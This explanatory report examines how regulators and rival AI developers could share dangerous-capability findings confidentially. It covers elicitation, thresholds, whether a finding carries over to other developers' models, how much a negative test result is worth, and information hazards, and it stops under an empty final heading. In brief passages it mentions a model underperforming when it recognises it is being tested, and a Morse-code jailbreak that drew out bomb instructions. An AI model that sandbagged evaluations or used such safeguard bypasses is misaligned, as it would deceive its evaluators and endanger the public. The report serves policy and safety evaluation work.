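# Confidential sharing of dangerous-capability findings among regulators and rival AI developers

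## What a dangerous-capability finding is and who might need to know about it

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence from tests that an AI model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as materially helping someone with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. These findings come mainly from frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from a few government bodies that test those companies' models. Much of the testing takes place before a model is released, so a finding can exist before anyone has been harmed and while only a few people know of it.

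When a government learns of a finding at one company, it has reason to wonder whether other companies' models can do the same thing. Confidential sharing lets a developer tell a regulator or its rivals about a finding while keeping the information from everyone else. The conditions for sharing are hard to get right because a full account of a finding can help a reader reproduce the capability and can expose trade secrets. Sharing between competitors can also conflict with laws against collusion.

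### How a developer tests for a dangerous capability

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist, so developers use proxy tests. Some are exams that a computer can mark. In others, people work through part of a dangerous project with the model's help, and specialists judge the result. A raw score means little without a human comparison. Testers compare the model with experts to learn whether it could replace scarce expertise, and they study novices to learn how much it helps a beginner.

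They also have to get the model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, extra training or other methods, which is called elicitation. Finally, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which it has said extra safeguards or restrictions apply.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one company does this work. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team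 would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

For CB-1, Anthropic used three automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which experts had averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that involve planning the acquisition of a pathogen from beginning to end; Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The model did worse at designing DNA fragments that would pass gene-synthesis companies' screening and still assemble into a virus, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that a good score is strong evidence that the designs would work in a laboratory.

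The human-run tests gave less clear results. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate defensive exercise, teams of biologists and language-model specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

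All of these results depend on elicitation, which is how well testers bring out what a model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test even if it has the relevant knowledge. Anthropic therefore ran much of the biology work on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and participants generally had web search, research tools and the model's extended reasoning. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

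No formula converts the scores into a verdict, so Anthropic had to use judgement. In its summary, it judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed discussion it is more cautious, saying that the question is hard to settle with full confidence and that it treats the model as over the line to be safe. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes that take an expert to catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants. This makes the finding harder to extend to another company's model, because a regulator could rerun an automated exam fairly cheaply but would have to assemble a panel of weapons experts again.

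In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a sharper complaint about the successor model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, but he wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise that he quotes, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider cannot tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold. Anthropic can also change its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A regulator who is told that a model is "below CB-2" is therefore getting one company's reading of mixed evidence, against a standard that the company sets and revises.

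### The parts of a finding

A finding has several parts, and a developer can disclose some and withhold others. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published at least some information about each part.

| Part of the finding | What Anthropic published about Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- |
| That the capability exists | The model may well be able to help people with basic technical training towards a known biological or chemical weapon |
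| How strong it is | 0.58 on the virology questions against 0.221 for experts; a median of 2 out of 4 from biologists; short of CB-2 |
| How testers elicited it | In outline: a version without the usual safeguards, with web search, research tools and extended reasoning |
| What produced it in training | In general terms: a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models |
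| What safeguards hold it back | Real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks, security against theft of the model |

A model's capabilities are distinct from its safeguards, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both products, but whether a member of the public could use that capability through Fable depends on how well the safeguards work.

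The elicitation method is the technique testers used to bring out a capability, such as particular prompts or extra training. A developer can report that its model beat experts at virology questions without sharing the method. But a reader who knows nothing about the method cannot tell how hard the testers tried, and so cannot know whether the score is close to the best the model can do or far below it.

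### Who has a use for which part

Learning that a capability exists, and roughly how strong it is, may be enough to prompt another developer to test its own models. The elicitation method would let that developer test as thoroughly as the first one did, but it might also help it build a more capable product. An account of what in the training produced the capability would help even more with that. A company has most reason to guard the method and the training account, but both are also useful for safety. For example, a rival that knew which data had produced a weapons skill could leave that data out of its own training.

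A regulator needs to know whether the evidence is sound and whether the finding is likely to apply to other companies' models, so it will want at least part of the method. It also needs to know about the safeguards, because the right decision about a strong capability may depend on how good they are.

Agencies that defend against the threat need much less information. A cyber defence agency needs to know what kind of attack has become easier and roughly when attackers will be able to carry it out, but it doesn't need the training recipe. Britain's arrangement works roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, tracks how fast their hacking ability grows. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security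 Centre (NCSC), which publishes advice to businesses. Makers of synthetic DNA can likewise tighten their screening once they know that models are learning to evade it.

The public has an interest in knowing that a capability exists, roughly how strong it is and what the developer has done about it. But the public also includes the people everyone else wants to keep the method from. Anthropic compromised by publishing a redacted version of its August risk report.

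### Sharing, reporting and response

Three established terms describe how safety information moves, and people often use them interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between them. The Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit through which member AI companies share safety and security information.

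The FMF defines information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in more than one direction and takes place in anticipation of problems. It depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value once participants fear that what they contribute will bring them a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, and a law or an order usually requires it. Incident response is the operational work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering. The affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead it, often under time pressure.

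A finding made before any harm has occurred does not fit easily among these. A duty to report incidents does not obviously apply, because there has been no incident. There is also no damage to contain, although the developer may urgently need to decide whether to delay a release or tighten access.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would treat such a finding as something to share. One of its examples is a developer voluntarily briefing a government agency on a novel capability or on early results from red-teaming (tests in which people play the attacker). It also says that voluntary channels generally suit precursor events, which are warning signs too minor for a formal report. Its members have agreed to share three kinds of information with one another, including "capabilities of concern". In slides for a workshop two days after the brief, the FMF added that it takes no part in mandatory incident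 reporting.

That is a reasonable place to put a finding if the recipients only want to learn from it, but less so if one of them can restrict products. The FMF warns that companies will limit what they contribute if taking part in a sharing forum exposes them to reporting requirements, and they would have more reason to hold back if a briefing could lead to limits on their own models. Any mandatory scheme would bind the FMF's members, so their preference for voluntary channels is unsurprising, but the incentive the FMF describes is real. Voluntary sharing also sets no deadline, and a finding as serious as an incident can reach the government only if someone chooses to mention it.

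### What one developer's finding means for the others

A regulator that learns of a dangerous-capability finding about developer A's model then has to decide what to do about developers B, C and D. If it tests, warns or restricts them because of the evidence about A's model, it is extending the finding to them.

An evaluator may have strong evidence about one developer's models and none about its rivals', as a case from December 2026 shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the weakly defended company network that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to solve in April, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, with their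 cyber safeguards disabled. The range had not yet produced evidence about other developers, whose frontier models UK AISI expects to test in the future.

There is reason to suspect that other developers' models have the ability too. Earlier in the year, AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from two different companies, were both well ahead of its trend for cyber ability. But OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If one model can lack the ability while another from the same company has it reliably, a rival that is slightly behind may not have it.

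This uncertainty hardly matters for a warning to defenders. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that frontier models have changed the risk calculation for all organisations, and that is true whichever company's model an attacker might use. The uncertainty matters more for a restriction, because a restriction falls on particular companies.

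The US government faced that choice in June and acted against one company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that an export control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the two models, and that Anthropic disabled them for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence, apparently about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for the order, and objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

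This account comes from Anthropic, the company subject to the order, and the government may have known more than it told Anthropic. The two sides also seem to have been arguing about different parts of a finding. The government was apparently concerned about a hole in the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the capability they were meant to block was common. If Anthropic was right, other developers could still sell the same capability after the order. But an order against every developer, based on evidence about one, could have stopped models that had no such problem. To choose sensibly, a regulator has to find out what B, C and D can do. It can ask them to run the test, but then it has to tell them what to look for, which it learned from A.

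## What a regulator must know to apply one developer's finding to others

Suppose developer A reports that its model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and a regulator wants to know whether developer B's model can do so too. The regulator can reason from one model to the other if four premises hold:

1. A's result is valid, so A's model really has the capability.
2. B's model shares whatever produced the capability in A's model.
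3. A method that elicited the capability in A's model would also work on B's.
4. A and B measure the capability against the same threshold.

How much of this the regulator has to establish depends on what it plans to do. It needs little more than a suspicion to order B to run a test, because a good test will show whether the suspicion was right. To restrict B's model without testing it, the regulator needs all four premises. If one of them turns out to be false, the regulator can no longer rely on A's finding, but B's model could still be dangerous because B may have reached the same capability by another route.

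### Whether A's result is valid

The regulator needs developer A's scores, the human comparison, the conditions of each test and enough of the raw evidence to judge whether A read it correctly. Without these, it may restrict the whole industry because of a false alarm at A.

Public reports are a poor substitute for confidential sharing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers report chemical and biological test results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive. Testers also tend to examine one AI tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several, and it is unclear whether the tests understate or overstate the risk.

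Two reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, show how much of the evidence for a published conclusion can remain confidential. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied substantially on non-public evidence such as internal test suites. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from accelerating other developers.

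Both assessments concerned automated research rather than weapons, but a regulator checking a weapons finding would probably face the same obstacle. It would need the kind of inside access METR had, and even that might not be enough, because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Whether B's model shares the cause

To apply developer A's finding to developer B, the regulator needs to know what in A's training produced the capability and whether B did anything similar. If the cause was a dataset that only A owns, B's model may well lack the capability, but if it was general skill at science and coding, every developer at A's level probably has the same problem. A may not know the cause, since dangerous capabilities can emerge without anyone intending them.

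A regulator without this information has to choose whom to test by some outward sign of similarity, and the obvious signs are weak. One is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly the same. A regulator that grouped models by pretraining would have treated them as alike, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127. Lorica credits a large part of that difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well.

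In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss misses a lot because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan was discussing whether developers should use loss to limit the pace of AI progress, not weapons findings, but the drawback carries over because skill at science and coding is much of what biology and cyber tests measure. Kaplan also notes that developers rarely share loss data, so a regulator usually can't make even this rough comparison from outside.

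OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers by the same measure, under its other name, perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The figures don't yet allow a comparison, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which other developers presumably cannot use (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

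*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for measuring perplexity, but that gaming is a bigger concern. A company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, which would tell them much more about the model than its perplexity.

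It is easier to argue that A and B are similar when the finding concerns a weakness in a model's safeguards. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that AI failures, like software vulnerabilities, may transfer between models. For this kind of finding, the regulator has to know whether B's safeguards resemble A's, and B's training data matters much less.

### Whether A's method would work on B's model

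The regulator needs the elicitation method, including the prompts, the tools, any extra training and the amount of computing the testers allowed. It also needs some reason to think the method would work on models other than A's. For example, Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on a version of its model without the usual safeguards, and a developer that keeps no such version could not repeat those tests unchanged. If the regulator doesn't have the method, B will test with its existing methods, and a failure to find the capability may only show that those methods are weaker than A's.

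Differences in elicitation can affect test results more than differences between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the evaluator Apollo Research that models which fail a task without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers supply them. The review also cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks that take a model many steps, the choice of elicitation changed the results much more than the model version did. If that still holds, a gap between A's score and B's may be due more to how the two teams tested than to differences between the models.

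The amount spent is part of the method. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports an experiment that used completed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to work out how each model would have done on a smaller budget. Success rose with both dollars and tokens, because extra budget typically allowed longer exploration and more commands. But on a second test, of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more spending did not meaningfully improve results. So B can't copy A's budget and assume that it has tried equally hard.

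Sometimes testers miss a harmful capability because they haven't thought of the method that elicits it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities may be sensitive to share, because describing a method can help others produce the capability.

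### What a negative result is worth

A made-up example shows how much the method can matter. Suppose that B's model has a 50% chance of having the capability. If it does, B's old test detects it 30% of the time, and a test using A's method detects it 90% of the time. Neither test gives false positives.

Among 100 developers in B's position, 50 would have the capability. The old test would detect it in 15 of them and miss it in 35, so 85 developers would get a negative result and 35 of those results, or about 41%, would be wrong. A's method would detect it in 45 and miss it in 5, so 5 of the 55 negative results, or about 9%, would be wrong. In general, if p is the chance that a developer has the capability before testing and d is the detection rate, the chance after one negative result is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

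The starting chance also matters, and knowing the cause helps the regulator estimate it. The regulator might raise its estimate to 80% on learning that B trained on the same data as A, or lower it to 10% on learning that B left that data out.

| Chance before testing | After a negative result on B's old test | After a negative result using A's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
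| 80% | 74% | 29% |

If there is an 80% chance before testing that B's model has the capability, the chance is still more than one in four after the better test finds nothing. If the initial chance is 10%, a negative result on the better test lowers it by only about six percentage points more than one on the old test, which may not justify sharing a sensitive method.

Whether 9% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Kaur (2026) derives a rule for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A regulator that considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should clear a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. In the example, starting from even odds, reaching that threshold would take two negative results with A's method or thirteen with B's old test.

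That arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent. For Kaur, this means someone must start the procedure again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial. Repetition also can't fix a test that lacks something essential. If B's old test misses the capability because it never gives the model a necessary tool, all thirteen runs will miss it.

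A regulator won't know whether a test detects 30% or 90% of cases unless somebody measures its detection rate. Kaur says this takes a positive control, a model known to have the capability. A's model is the obvious candidate, and running B's old test on it would give a first estimate of that test's detection rate. Developers routinely build such reference models, Kaur writes, but almost none report the detection rate, and without it nobody can weigh a negative result. The estimate from A's model may also be too high, because the test will detect less in B's model if that model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms.

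The assumption of no false positives could also fail. When A's method includes extra training on weapons-related material, the training might teach B's model something it could not do before. A positive result would then show that B's model can learn the capability, but not that B is already selling it. That would still be worth knowing if criminals could steal the model and train it themselves. Negative results are also less informative when a test succeeds on nearly every model. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed attempts with that procedure are slightly less evidence of safety than one failed attempt with a procedure whose rates are 90% and 10%.

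### Whether A and B use the same threshold

Other developers besides Anthropic also set their own thresholds, and similar wording does not guarantee a similar standard. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two companies could adopt the same wording and still disagree about how much help meets the threshold.

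The regulator needs to know each developer's threshold, which version of it applied during testing, and which scores the developer accepts as evidence that a model has crossed it. Otherwise, when one developer reports a result above its threshold and another reports one below, the regulator can't tell whether the models or the standards differ. A regulator with its own threshold could avoid this problem, but it would still need comparable scores.

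Test results that a regulator can compare across developers are hard to find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks (standard test sets) rank the same models in contradictory orders and report fragmented measures. This evidence is indirect, because those benchmarks mostly test how safely an AI agent behaves rather than whether it could help build a weapon, but nothing suggests that weapons tests are more uniform. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

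Developers also differ in how fully they describe their elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 75% on its justification that its elicitation matched what a real attacker could do. The developer named techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and linked its effort to attackers' resources, but it did not say how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning, which another company would need to know to match the effort.

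Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests measuring testing efforts on a common scale, which counts the expert hours spent attacking a model and discounts them for limited independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count in full, and an hour with only the public interface would count for a fifth. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, and hours are a crude measure of skill. Still, a regulator would learn more from two totals on this scale than from two statements that testing was extensive.

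A better solution is for one tester to examine both models. UK AISI did this with The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to solve. *How good is Mythos?* recounts that the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range. The regulator still has to ask what counts as success, because people could say a model "solved" a range whether it succeeded in one attempt or in all of them, and an attacker would care about the difference. Mythos Preview qualified by finishing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy range in every completed run.

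Government institutes in several countries have tried to develop common methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises and finds none since the last, which dates from July 2025 and did not include the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that last exercise. Its organisers cared more about learning how to test AI agents than about the models' results. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they had to adapt some tasks from chatbot tests and used simulated tools. This work is useful, but it does not give a regulator a standard test to apply to A and B next month.

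### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

The most detailed plan for getting findings to the people who need them dates from June 2024. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) gives a short version for the US Congress. The full version, based on interviews with 66 experts, calls the process Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, where "dual-use" means that a capability could serve either attack or defence. The plan borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately, so the maker can fix it before attackers hear of it.

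The plan has three roles. Finders discover a capability; they may be developers, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. A coordinator receives reports, sorts them by urgency and passes the important ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies and other firms, such as makers of synthetic DNA. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. They estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of which would initially come from five to ten companies.

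One of the plan's scenarios shows how it is meant to work. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cyber defence agency. The agency checks the result and escalates it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. The government and the developer then use the model to find and patch weaknesses. When a foreign adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

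In this story nobody has to apply the finding to another American developer, because patching protects against every model. But the plan also expects defenders to check that peer companies' models pose no similar danger, and whether they could do so depends on what the report contains.

According to an appendix to the full version, a report would identify the developer and the model and mark how sensitive the information is. It would fully describe the dangerous-capability tests, their size and scope, and their results, and list current and planned safeguards. It would also cover the computing used in training, including the number and location of the chips. The appendix leaves out the model's architecture, training datasets, and training and fine-tuning techniques because these are commercially sensitive and thieves might target them to build competing systems. Another appendix advises agencies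 not to gather any insights about how to achieve a capability, and certainly not to pass them to private companies.

These exclusions conflict with one of the plan's own suggestions. In a table of possible responses, it suggests that governments order tests of models trained on a similar scale, or of models "using similar post-training enhancements", to find out whether a capability is more widespread. Post-training enhancements are what a developer adds after the main training, such as fine-tuning, tools or software that helps a model work through a long task. A regulator could use the report's computing figures to identify models of similar scale, though scale is a weak guide, but it could not identify models with similar enhancements because it would not know how A had fine-tuned its own.

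The plan's second scenario has the same difficulty. Academic researchers find, through "creative use of scaffolding and fine-tuning", that a biological design tool can produce dangerous pathogens. (Scaffolding is the supporting software around a model.) The lead agency then monitors related tools for increases in capability. To look for the same increase in those tools, it would have to know what the researchers did.

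The conflict is smaller on a generous reading. Neither the list of contents nor the list of exclusions names elicitation methods, and a "full accounting" of the tests could include the prompts and tools. The regulator could then learn how A had tested without asking for A's training recipe. But a developer may use the same fine-tuning technique to build a better product and to find out what its model can do, so a rule that keeps fine-tuning techniques out of reports will sometimes keep out the elicitation method too.

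The proposers listed as open questions what a report should contain and how the system should handle capabilities that appear only after such enhancements. They also noted interviewees' warning that a test built for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's, but did not try to solve that problem.

### What became of the proposal

The plan relied on Executive Order 14110, which in 2024 required developers of the most advanced models to report certain test results to BIS. President Trump has since revoked the order. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen that a new administration might overturn the requirement, and had suggested a fallback in which developers would share findings under contracts limiting what agencies could do with them. Mehta notes that neither BIS nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models under agreements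 with developers, has a mandate to collect compulsory reports of AI incidents or to enforce such reporting.

Proposals still use the division into finders, coordinator and defenders, although the order is no longer in force. Mehta applies it to models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell, and proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law. Related work covers flaws in AI systems more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends centres that would send each report to the developers and agencies subscribed to its subject, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a reporting system with a machine-readable format and special handling for sensitive content.

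Mehta's version would give a regulator more information for applying a finding to other developers. The coordinator would look for signs of the same problem at several companies, and reports would include test material, transcripts and traces of successful attacks. Mehta intends the format to let companies avoid disclosing trade secrets. But a transcript of a successful test can reveal much of the elicitation method, and the working groups of defenders would include technical staff on rotation from the AI companies.

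## How describing an elicitation method can spread the capability

A transcript that helps a regulator test developer B's model could also help a criminal or a competitor elicit the same capability. This makes the transcript an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition includes information that might spread, a confidential report in a regulator's files is already an information hazard if it could leak.

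### Idea, data and attention

Bostrom, a philosopher, sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details. His example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared team with the idea can work out the rest, and merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a warning about an especially potent one shortens the search.

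A dangerous-capability finding contains both an idea, that a model can do the dangerous thing, and data, including the prompts, tools and training that testers used to show it. A public warning also draws attention to the capability. In practice, the line between idea and data is blurry. If a developer reveals only that the capability appeared after testers gave the model a certain kind of tool, it hasn't given detailed instructions, but a skilled team might need no more than that to reproduce the result.

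Concealing an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. A heavily redacted report on one kind of weapon could lead an adversary to that conclusion.

### Misusers and rivals

Capability spillover is the capability others gain by learning what a developer's model can do or how testers showed it. Those who gain can be people who would misuse the capability or rival developers who would build it sooner. Bostrom calls the first danger an enemy hazard and the second a competitiveness hazard, which requires no ill will from the rival. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that giving outside testers full details of training data could let competitors replicate a company's methods and adversaries exploit them.

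Criminals and rival developers want different information. A criminal mostly needs a way to get harmful help from an existing model, so a trick for getting past developer A's safeguards is valuable to criminals but of little use to a rival trying to build a better model. A large-scale training recipe is useful to a rival, but few criminals could afford to use it. Some methods help both groups. Scaffolding (supporting software), for example, can improve a rival's product and make a criminal's attack more effective.

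If developer B reaches the capability sooner and releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), criminals can get the capability too.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) discusses governments such as those of the United States and China. It draws another distinction, between research that advances AI capabilities worldwide and research that helps a rival catch up with the leader. Safety work can do either. One of the paper's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models safer and also makes them perform better.

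Disclosing an elicitation method can affect a developer's interests and the public's differently. If the method speeds up every developer equally, the developer that shared it keeps its lead, but society has less time to prepare. If it only helps a rival catch up, the developer that shared it loses business, and the harm to the public depends on how careful the rival is.

### How much the bare fact reveals

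OpenAI's o1 is the best-known case of rivals quickly matching a capability whose developer had kept the details secret. When OpenAI released a preview of the model in September 2024, it explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but it withheld the training details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with similar results. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead with new closed models within months, and that an update to R1 soon brought it close to them again.

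So a strong competitor did not need OpenAI's full method. What DeepSeek gained from the announcement is much less clear, because it may already have been working on the same idea, and developers can also learn from a rival's model by training on its outputs.

More recently, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) traced how quickly cybersecurity abilities first shown by leading systems reached open-weight models.

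| What the open-weight models matched | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| Closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Finding real software flaws unaided, with most reports correct | About 10 months |
| The same, with reports as reliable as an expert's | About 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview's rate of building working exploits on one browser benchmark | 4 months |

The last row is the most relevant to secrecy, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months later, built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts in Anthropic's comparison, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The figures for real software are upper bounds, because they depend on when somebody first documented a success. The gap seems to be shrinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models perform about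 as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while evaluations from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

These delays show that keeping a model and its training details private does not protect a lead for long. It is unclear whether announcing the capability helped rivals catch up, because nobody knows how long GLM 5.3 would have taken if Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3's developers had other signs that the capability was achievable. Lbath and colleagues found that AI agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help by October 2025, six months before Anthropic's announcement.

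The time a criminal needs can be shorter or longer than the gap between two release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes that gap from the time a particular group takes to find an adequate substitute, and both from the time the group takes to mount an attack. A sophisticated group might get a substitute sooner through another channel, while an amateur might need months to use an already public model.

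### A test of disclosure as a cause

Programming contests provide better evidence about cause. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied a series of contests to solve hard computational problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the leading solutions immediately. In later ones, the organisers hid solutions for the first two days and then revealed them. Over equal intervals, competitors set about 2.3 times as many new records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden.

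Yin and Wang argue that most progress comes from small improvements to the best solution so far, and only people who can see that solution can make them. Everyone else has to improve a worse solution or make a large advance on their own. In Yin and Wang's mathematical model of closed contests, after n attempts the current leader's chance of setting a new record falls roughly as 1/ln n, and everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the leader's chance halves, while everyone else's falls by 99%. Data from closed data-science contests broadly fit this pattern.

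AI development differs from these contests in important ways. The contestants saw complete solutions, so the result concerns the release of a method and provides little evidence about the effect of announcing that a capability exists. A new record in the contests could also be a tiny improvement. AI companies can also learn from one another through hiring and published research, among other ways. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a rival gains more from learning a method than from learning only that the capability exists.

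### How much a method can add

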